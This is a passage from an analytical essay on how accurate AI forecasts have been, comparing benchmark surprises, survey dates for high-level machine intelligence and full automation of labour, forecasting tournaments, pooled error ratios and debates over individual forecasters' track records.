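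### Impressive and useful

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Both trials fit his description. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, since its respondents forecast benchmarks fairly well but had mixed results on real-world effects. Epoch AI adds that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. RE-Bench, for example, gives quick feedback on a few separate problems, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

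The main evidence against Patel's view is revenue. AI companies earned almost twice what the survey's respondents had forecast, although many of those respondents expected rapid progress. If revenue measures usefulness, AI became useful faster than even they expected.

Revenue is better evidence than a test score, because customers can stop paying for a tool that doesn't help them, but it is an imperfect measure. The developers in METR's first trial still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down, and many kept using Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be worth paying for even when it is slower. Revenue can also grow because more people buy a tool, without the tool becoming more useful to each of them.

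Mistaken belief alone probably can't explain revenue growing almost fivefold in a year. By late 2025, METR was losing participants who would rather give up the pay than work without AI half the time. Patel's description fits the first half of 2025 better than the months that followed, and it fits programming and laboratory work better than the market as a whole.

### Which early results carry over

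An early result is good evidence that forecasters underestimated real ability when the test directly measures that ability and the problems are new. This applies to the Olympiad and to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, since beating a champion at Go is the ability in question. On older public tests, a jump as large as the one on MATH is still some evidence, but a gain of a few points near the top of SWE-bench Verified may come from leaked answers or faulty tests.

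An early benchmark score is poor evidence that forecasters underestimated real ability when the test stands in for something larger, such as maintaining a software project or helping a beginner in a laboratory. Forecasters who underestimated scores on programming and virology tests did not necessarily underestimate AI's usefulness in those fields, and the people who forecast the results of the two trials overestimated it.

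The gap between benchmark scores and usefulness may close with time. METR's returning developers may have saved nearly as much time by late 2025 as they had expected to save that spring, and models now give better laboratory advice than they did during the biology trial. An early score could therefore be a reasonable sign of later usefulness. The delay in programming is about a year if METR's weak follow-up data are right, and the delay in biology is unknown.

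## Whether errors about single tasks say anything about general AI

The programming and biology trials tested whether high scores in a field led to useful work in that same field. It is a much larger step to conclude from single tasks solved earlier than forecast that general AI will also arrive earlier. Forecasters have often estimated dates for both in the same questionnaire, but they can put the tasks too late and general AI too early.

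### Two kinds of record

A task forecast predicts when machines will manage one thing, such as folding laundry, while a general forecast predicts when they will be able to do every kind of work, or nearly every kind. Since 2016, graders have scored dozens of task forecasts and found some too early and others too late. Until general AI exists, a general forecast can be shown to be too early but not too late. So far, the dates in general forecasts have either passed without general AI or are still in the future. I. J. Good guessed 1978 in 1962, and by 1970 he had changed his date to about 1994, give or take ten years, according to Muehlhauser. That range has also passed, as has Elon Musk's much more recent date of 2025.

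Some researchers think general AI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Among them, 22.3% said that general AI existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. But Cybernews defined general AI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task. The sample is also so small that chance alone could move either figure by about eight points.

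### The last task sets the date

If general AI means machines that can do every task, it arrives when the last task does. Writing *T* for the arrival date of each of *n* tasks:

*T*(all) = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

Suppose a forecaster predicts when AI will be able to do each of ten tasks. The forecasts for nine of them are 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 20 years, and the forecast for the tenth, which requires skilled hands, is 30 years. AI then becomes able to do each of the nine in half the forecast time, and the tenth six years later than forecast.

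| What arrives | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine easier tasks | 4 to 20 years | 2 to 10 years | 0.5 |
| The tenth task | 30 years | 36 years | 1.2 |
| All ten tasks | 30 years | 36 years | 1.2 |
| Any nine of the ten | 20 years | 10 years | 0.5 |

The geometric mean of the ten task ratios is 0.55, so the forecaster greatly underestimated progress on these tasks. However, the same forecaster expected general AI too soon.

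The last row shows how much the word "every" matters in a definition of general AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines general AI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. Early results matter much more for a date defined this way, because the hardest tenth of jobs can't delay it.

Uncertainty pushes the date for all tasks later still. If AI has a 50% chance of mastering each of ten tasks by 2040, and the tasks are independent, its chance of mastering all ten by then is 1 in 1,024. For an even chance of mastering all ten, it would need about a 93% chance on each. Real tasks are not independent, because one new technique can help with several, so the true chance in this example lies between 1 in 1,024 and 50%. However the tasks are related, the chance of mastering all of them by a given year can't exceed the chance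 for the least likely one, so the median date for mastering all tasks should never be earlier than the median date for any single task.

Researchers' forecasts are inconsistent, because they put machines that can do everything before AI that can solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. VentureBeat reports that in the 2023 survey, the median forecast for solving such a problem was 27 years, or 2050, while the same survey's date for machines that can do everything was 2047. In the 2024 round, the date for the mathematical problem was about 2054, according to Todd, and the date for machines that can do everything was 2042.

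The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still fail for years on a problem none of them has solved. Different random groups of respondents also answered the two questions. But the twelve-year gap suggests that many people who gave a date for "every task" weren't thinking of the hardest tasks.

### Two questions about doing everything

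The surveys ask respondents when AI will reach two general milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour (FAOL) when they could do so in every occupation. Both definitions exclude work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

| Round | Median for HLMI | Median for FAOL | Gap |
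|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. The 2019 survey is missing because, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, its organisers changed the definition of HLMI.

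An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet researchers put it at least 56 years later in every round of the survey. The survey team does not know why. One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption.

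The order of the questions also differed. Before dating FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and dated that too. This took them through the last-task argument just before they gave the general date. People answering the HLMI question had no such prompt and may have imagined a very capable system instead of the task hardest to automate. This explanation is a guess, and even if it is right, the later dates aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may overestimate how hard surgery is to automate.

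These forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for dates or probabilities. In 2023, researchers asked for dates put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer was 70 years among researchers asked for a date, and 10% among those asked for the chance within 50 years.

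Adamczewski tested how much the result depends on the way the survey team combines these answers:

- **Fitting.** The type of curve that the team fits to each person's three answers can match only two of them exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Curves that pass through all three points changed the overall result very little.
- **Averaging.** Averaging the dates themselves is hopeless, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean wait for an even chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. The team instead averages everyone's probability for each year. Adamczewski takes the middle person's probability, which makes a large difference, though he has very low confidence that his method is better.
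- **Combining.** Adamczewski also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers. With his other changes, this gives a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The same 2023 answers can therefore support a date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date, the earliest of the three, has been reported far more widely than the FAOL date. The average probability of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 may also match almost no one's view, because one large group of researchers gave probabilities near zero and another gave ones near 100%.

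The researchers also estimated how much progress their own field had made towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending those estimates at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI in 2023 and far less than the 93 years forecast for FAOL. But the median describes a typical field, and general AI would require human-level performance in the slowest field too.

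### Short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs

If people who forecast near events well also agreed about distant ones, their record on single tasks would help to choose between predicted dates for general AI. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a partial check. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

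This shows only that neither side of the argument was more accurate over the short range. It does not show that good short-range forecasters are poor long-range ones, because nobody knows the long-range outcomes yet. The test was also weak. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants, such as superforecasters and domain experts, differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little variation in accuracy to relate to anything else. The 38 questions ranged from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, so someone could do well on them without understanding AI.

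Participants in the tournament (XPT) also forecast when "advanced AI" would arrive. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median of 2060 for superforecasters, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and 2046 for experts, with a range from 2029 to 2097. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. The last-task problem applies here on a small scale, because rapid gains in programming and question answering would not bring the date forward if learning the game or fooling the judges took longer.

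Superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, and they also underestimated AI benchmark results by more. That doesn't necessarily mean the experts' date for advanced AI is better. The tournament will provide some evidence in 2030, when a question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists 9%, although only five specialists answered.

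Some of the longer-range answers are inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070, because any event that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Hadshar also found that superforecasters, when asked directly about general AI, expected it much later than "advanced AI". They gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply.

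Metaculus's forecast date for "weakly general" AI was 2028 in October 2022, when the tournament closed, and 23 August 2028 in July 2026. The date barely moved even though AI exceeded forecasters' expectations on MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad in the meantime. The question requires one system to pass a list of tests, so passing one of them early does little to bring the date forward unless that test was expected to be the last one passed.

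### Single tasks in the 1950s and 1960s

It is fairer to compare the task forecasts of the 2020s with old predictions about single tasks than with the general forecasts of the 1950s. Herbert Simon made two such predictions in a 1957 talk. He said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date.

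Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the talk, so Simon's chess forecast has a ratio of 4. The ratio for Good's 1978 date for general AI is about the same, but it is still rising. The music prediction is much harder to score because, as with the survey's pop songs, the answer depends on whose taste counts. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little "thinking or problem solving of military significance" on their own before 1980. To score that forecast, a grader would have to decide how much of this work counts as little.

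One forecast can't show that people in the 1950s generally expected AI to master individual tasks too early. Muehlhauser was collecting statements about general AI, so he had no reason to look for modest predictions about chess or translation that came true. People have also made errors as large as Simon's since 2016. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis has a ratio above 4, though it was a company's promise. Of the 20 tasks in the 2016 survey with median dates within ten years, AI managed between nine and fifteen on time or nearly so.

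The chess prediction is more useful for testing whether success at one task leads to general ability. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, some early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue could only play chess, and general AI did not follow.

### Should early successes bring the general date forward?

Some forecasters argue that because AI has repeatedly done single tasks sooner than expected, general AI will also come sooner than expected. Researchers seem to have reasoned this way after ChatGPT. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their dates for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, but their HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and their FAOL date 48 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the median task date had moved three years later while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. The researchers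 evidently don't derive their dates for general AI from their dates for tasks.

Errors about single tasks are evidence about general AI if the same cause speeds up every task, including the last to be automated. Modern language models are much better evidence of such a cause than Deep Blue was, since a single product managed five of the survey's tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested how widely progress spreads, using more than 6,000 text-based work tasks and over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. It found steady improvement across most of the tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will do most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97%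 of the time by 2030.

The study by Mertens and colleagues is good evidence that surprises carry over from one text task to another. It did not cover physical work, where laundry folding and driverless cars came later than forecast. A forecaster in 2016 who expected progress on all tasks to speed up together would have been wrong about robots.

Early successes could also help with the last task by speeding up AI research. In the ten-task example, nine tasks are complete after 10 years and the tenth needs 26 more at the old pace. If research then ran 1.3 times as fast, the tenth would arrive in year 30, as forecast. At 1.7 times, the speed-up that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in November 2026, it would arrive in year 25, five years early. At 1.1 times, it would arrive almost four years late.

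The answer therefore depends mainly on the size of the speed-up, which is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic researchers' own estimate that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but warns that this is probably too high. It also cites a comparison in which that model made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI Futures Project moved its date for fully automated coding three to five years later, largely because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Eleven months later, it moved its dates earlier again because it had raised its estimate of the speed-up.

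One pilot study asked forecasters how much success on one kind of task should change their view of the overall pace of AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in two years. AI forecasting experts said 20% and superforecasters 8%. On the assumption that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, presumably from the superforecasters' 8%. If so, the superforecasters thought such a success would more than double the chance of this acceleration but still leave it unlikely.

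Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up every remaining task. Rodney Brooks thinks that better robot hands need new mechanical designs, which somebody has to build and test, and surgery would need trials on patients. Earlier-than-forecast results on text tasks are a good reason to bring forward the forecast date for automating 90% of knowledge-work jobs. They are a weaker reason to bring forward the date for every occupation, because that date depends on how much research can speed up the automation of the slowest physical work.

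## Whether the recent record offsets the older record of optimism

Forecasters may want to adjust their date for general AI to account for other people's past mistakes. The failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s suggest a later date, while faster-than-expected progress on mathematics and language tests suggests an earlier one. The claim that the recent errors "offset" the older ones could mean any of four things. The table applies illustrative corrections to a forecast with a median of 20 years and an 80% range of 8 to 50 years.

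| Claim | Reasoning | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The errors cancel | Forecasters have been too fast about as often as too slow | 20 years, range 8 to 50 |
| The newer errors replace the older ones | Recent forecasters are the better guide, and AI did the tasks in about three-quarters of the time they expected | 15 years, range 6 to 38 |
| The errors only add uncertainty | Forecasters have missed by a factor of four in both directions | 20 years, range 5 to 80 |
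| The records can't be combined | Most of the newer errors are about single tasks and most of the older ones about general AI | 20 years, unless earlier forecasts of the same kind suggest a correction |

### The case for cancelling

The errors in the older and newer forecasts cancel only if forecasters have a steady bias that a correction could remove. The older forecasts must have been too optimistic and the newer ones too pessimistic, and both sets must come from similar people answering similar questions.

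The bias looks unsteady. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's benchmark scores and overestimated climate technology. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures, such as computing power and publication counts, though nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis. According to Alexander, Metaculus's date for a fairly weak form of general AI began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years and then fell again in 2022. If the errors average out, this unsteadiness need not matter to someone who knows only that a forecast concerns AI. But people usually know whether a forecast is about a robot or a language test, and the errors for those went in opposite directions.

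It is also doubtful that the older forecasters all expected too much. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: five of the earliest AI scientists, 18 members of a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and 23 people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He took this as a reason not to draw "any strong conclusions" from the forecasts.

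Some researchers were sceptical at the time. When Minsky offered in 1961 to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read print faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Shannon warned in 1963 that prophecies are usually "far too conservative", because people extend straight lines while technology grows exponentially. Some of the hype may also have been invented. Life magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but he denied saying it.

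Still, the founders' dated predictions, such as Simon's chess forecast and Good's 1978 date, were much too early, no matter how many of their colleagues disagreed. The older record is therefore good evidence that a few prominent people were biased toward predicting progress too early, but weak evidence about experts in general.

Forecasts that put general AI too far in the future are missing from the record because nobody can score them until it arrives. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that it was roughly 300 years away by asking people in various fields how far their field had come towards human ability in 20 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, said 5%. In 2022 Paul Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind she had used, and it solved nine. Hanson's forecast may be among the worst ever published, but nobody can count it as an error yet.

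The newer errors are mixed as well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that forecasters underestimated progress in 2023, as they had in 2022, but several groups' forecasts for MATH that year were close or slightly too high. Still, the underestimates of progress on language and mathematics tests are large and come from several independent groups. The claim that the recent record offsets the older optimism is best supported when limited to those subjects.

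The weakest part of the argument that the recent record offsets the older one is its assumption that the two are alike. AI's founders volunteered predictions about a field they led, while most recent forecasters answered fixed questions about particular tasks. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. Nobody has evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting general AI.

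*Hurdles of Using Forecasting as a Tool for Making Sense of AI Progress* (2023) suggests how skill at short-term questions could even mislead on long-term ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule for the next year but may be a bad one for the next thirty. Suppose the true chance of a pandemic is 2% a year. A forecaster who says 0% every year will outscore one who says 2% until a pandemic comes, which takes 50 years on average.

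Forecasters' recent underestimates of progress on tasks are some evidence about general AI, but they offset the older, overly optimistic forecasts of general AI only if both records measure the same bias, and there is little reason to think they do.

### A pooled ratio near 1

Pooling the ratios of actual to forecast waiting times shows what can go wrong. Simon's chess prediction gave 10 years and took 40, so its ratio is 4. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 35 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition. If AI did so in 2025, which is plausible but which no grader has confirmed, the wait was 9 years and the ratio is 0.26. The geometric mean of the two is

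√(4 × 0.257) ≈ 1.01

Each forecast was wrong by a factor of about four, although this result looks almost perfect. Inverting every ratio below 1 before averaging, so that 0.257 becomes 3.9, measures the size of the errors regardless of direction. The typical error is then a factor of 3.9.

| Forecasts pooled | Pooled ratio | Typical error, either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's chess and the Putnam | 1.01 | 3.9 times |
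| Those two, plus driverless taxis by 2021, counting Waymo's Phoenix service (0.8) | 0.94 | 2.7 times |
| Those two, plus driverless taxis by 2021, requiring wide availability (above 2) | Above 1.27 | Above 3.1 times |
| Those two, plus Musk's million robotaxis (above 4) | Above 1.6 | Above 3.9 times |
| Fifteen tasks from the 2016 survey | At least 0.95 | At least 1.5 times |
| Those fifteen, plus Simon's chess and the Putnam | At least 0.96 | At least 1.7 times |

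Adding Musk's promise about taxis can move the pooled figure to either side of 1, depending on what counts as a taxi service. An analyst could therefore choose whether to include it based on whether they want to show that forecasters expect progress too soon or that they need no correction. The method also gives one man's remark in 1957 the same weight as the median forecast of dozens of researchers.

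The fifteen survey tasks are the eleven that Alexander graded as complete, with his dates, and four that passed their forecast dates without a known success (StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and the 20-minute Atari task). The unfinished tasks are counted at the lowest ratios they could have, so the figures in the table are minimums. The eleven finished tasks alone have a pooled ratio of 0.76, which is the three-quarters used above to shorten the forecast from 20 years to 15. Adding the four late tasks raises the ratio to 0.95, which removes most of the apparent bias. Even 0.95 may be slightly low, because the set includes tasks that beat their 2026 forecasts but not those that missed them.

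The survey and the pair of famous errors have nearly the same pooled ratio, although the survey's forecasts were far better. A pooled ratio near 1 therefore doesn't show whether forecasters are reliable. It also doesn't justify leaving a particular forecast unadjusted, since the survey's errors for language and robots ran in opposite directions and offset each other in the average.

### What people have concluded

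In 2016 Muehlhauser considered the view that earlier hype makes current projections "likely to be over-optimistic", but he did not endorse correcting for it. He guessed that with fewer than 15 hours of study in the 1950s or 1960s he might have believed Simon and Minsky, but with more than 40 he would probably have been closer to Shannon and Pierce. If he is right, the early errors were partly avoidable and are weaker evidence about forecasters who study the subject carefully.

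*The AI Risk Spectrum* comes closest to saying that forecasters should be judged by their recent underestimates instead of their older optimism. It claims that researchers consistently underestimate progress in their own field, which leaves society's preparations "fundamentally miscalibrated". Its evidence is mostly about benchmarks, not general AI.

Steinhardt responded to the surprises of 2022 by registering his own forecasts, which he scored a year later in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. This is more useful than a general correction because new forecasts of the same kind can show whether the error persists.

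The Forecasting Research Institute calls accuracy on short-range questions only "limited evidence" so far about whose views of long-term risk to trust.

Some forecasters who expect fast progress have moved their dates later, and others have moved them earlier. After grading *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo moved one of its dates later. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated that AI able to do everything people can would arrive around 2052, but in 2022 she moved her median to 2040. Her reasons included surprisingly good language models, a lower bar for what counted, and mistakes in her original figures.

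Her model also assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%, according to a comment under the AI Futures Project's grading. Over five years, progress at 200% a year compounds to a 243-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold at 30%. Correcting a wrong input like this is better than shifting the final date by an average of past errors, because the reason for the change is known.

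Epoch AI doesn't think forecasters as a whole should "update much from overshooting" on SWE-bench Verified. But it suggests AI may be "an even bigger deal than we thought", because even respondents who expected rapid progress underestimated revenue.

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from forecasters' "underwhelming track record" that they should be more uncertain and avoid putting much probability on any one course of events. Part of its evidence is Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts, but the advice doesn't depend on it, because the predictions also contradict each other and many simply give a date 15 to 25 years away.

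Sceptics tend to expect the obstacles to come after machines gain an ability. Sarma and colleagues cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the view that general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies. On that view, an early benchmark result is weak evidence of how soon the economy will change. Brooks also distinguishes a technology's development from its spread. In March 2022, less than four months before Minerva's result on MATH, Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title gives no date or measure, so it can't count as a forecast that proved too slow.

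Alexander objects to correcting forecasts in either direction. He worries that people use uncertainty in both directions as an excuse to move the predicted date the way they already preferred, later if they consider forecasters gullible about new technology and earlier if they consider them complacent. He argues that forecasters already try to allow for both faults, so a reader who adjusts their answer replaces hundreds of considered guesses with a "spur-of-the-moment guess". In 2023 he estimated that AI that can do anything people can was 10 to 40 years away, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

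His argument is strong for forecasts of general AI, where there are no scored errors to correct for. It is weaker when the same people have answered the same kind of question before and a grader has measured how far off they were.

### Personal track records

People also disagree about which individuals the record vindicates. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022) criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky for implying that his predictions had done better than other people's. Jotto999 argued that forecasts count as a real track record only if they are recorded beforehand, are clear enough that people agree on the outcome, include probabilities, and are numerous enough to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

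Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky had not literally claimed a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo thought his own forecasts of general AI were better than Metaculus's, but admitted that he had hardly any record to prove it. He thought it was reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

Much of the discussion concerned an old debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson about whether a small project could suddenly build an AI powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson had expected AI to use Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing, but language models disproved this. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on the overall pace of AI, but that a takeover by a handful of people looked even less likely than before, since AI projects now cost billions. Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, warned that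 judging afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record.

The commenter habryka expected teams of about ten people to keep advancing the frontier. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

Yudkowsky's record has errors in both directions. He gave Olympiad gold a higher chance than Christiano did, but his estimate was still too low. In his youth, however, he believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel treats that belief as a sign of "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". He acknowledges that he cherry-picked his examples, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky was wrong.

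One critic replied that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that Garfinkel's method favours people who say little. Garfinkel answered that having important ideas first doesn't make someone's probabilities reliable. He thought the probabilities now mattered more, because people choosing careers or funding projects need to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.
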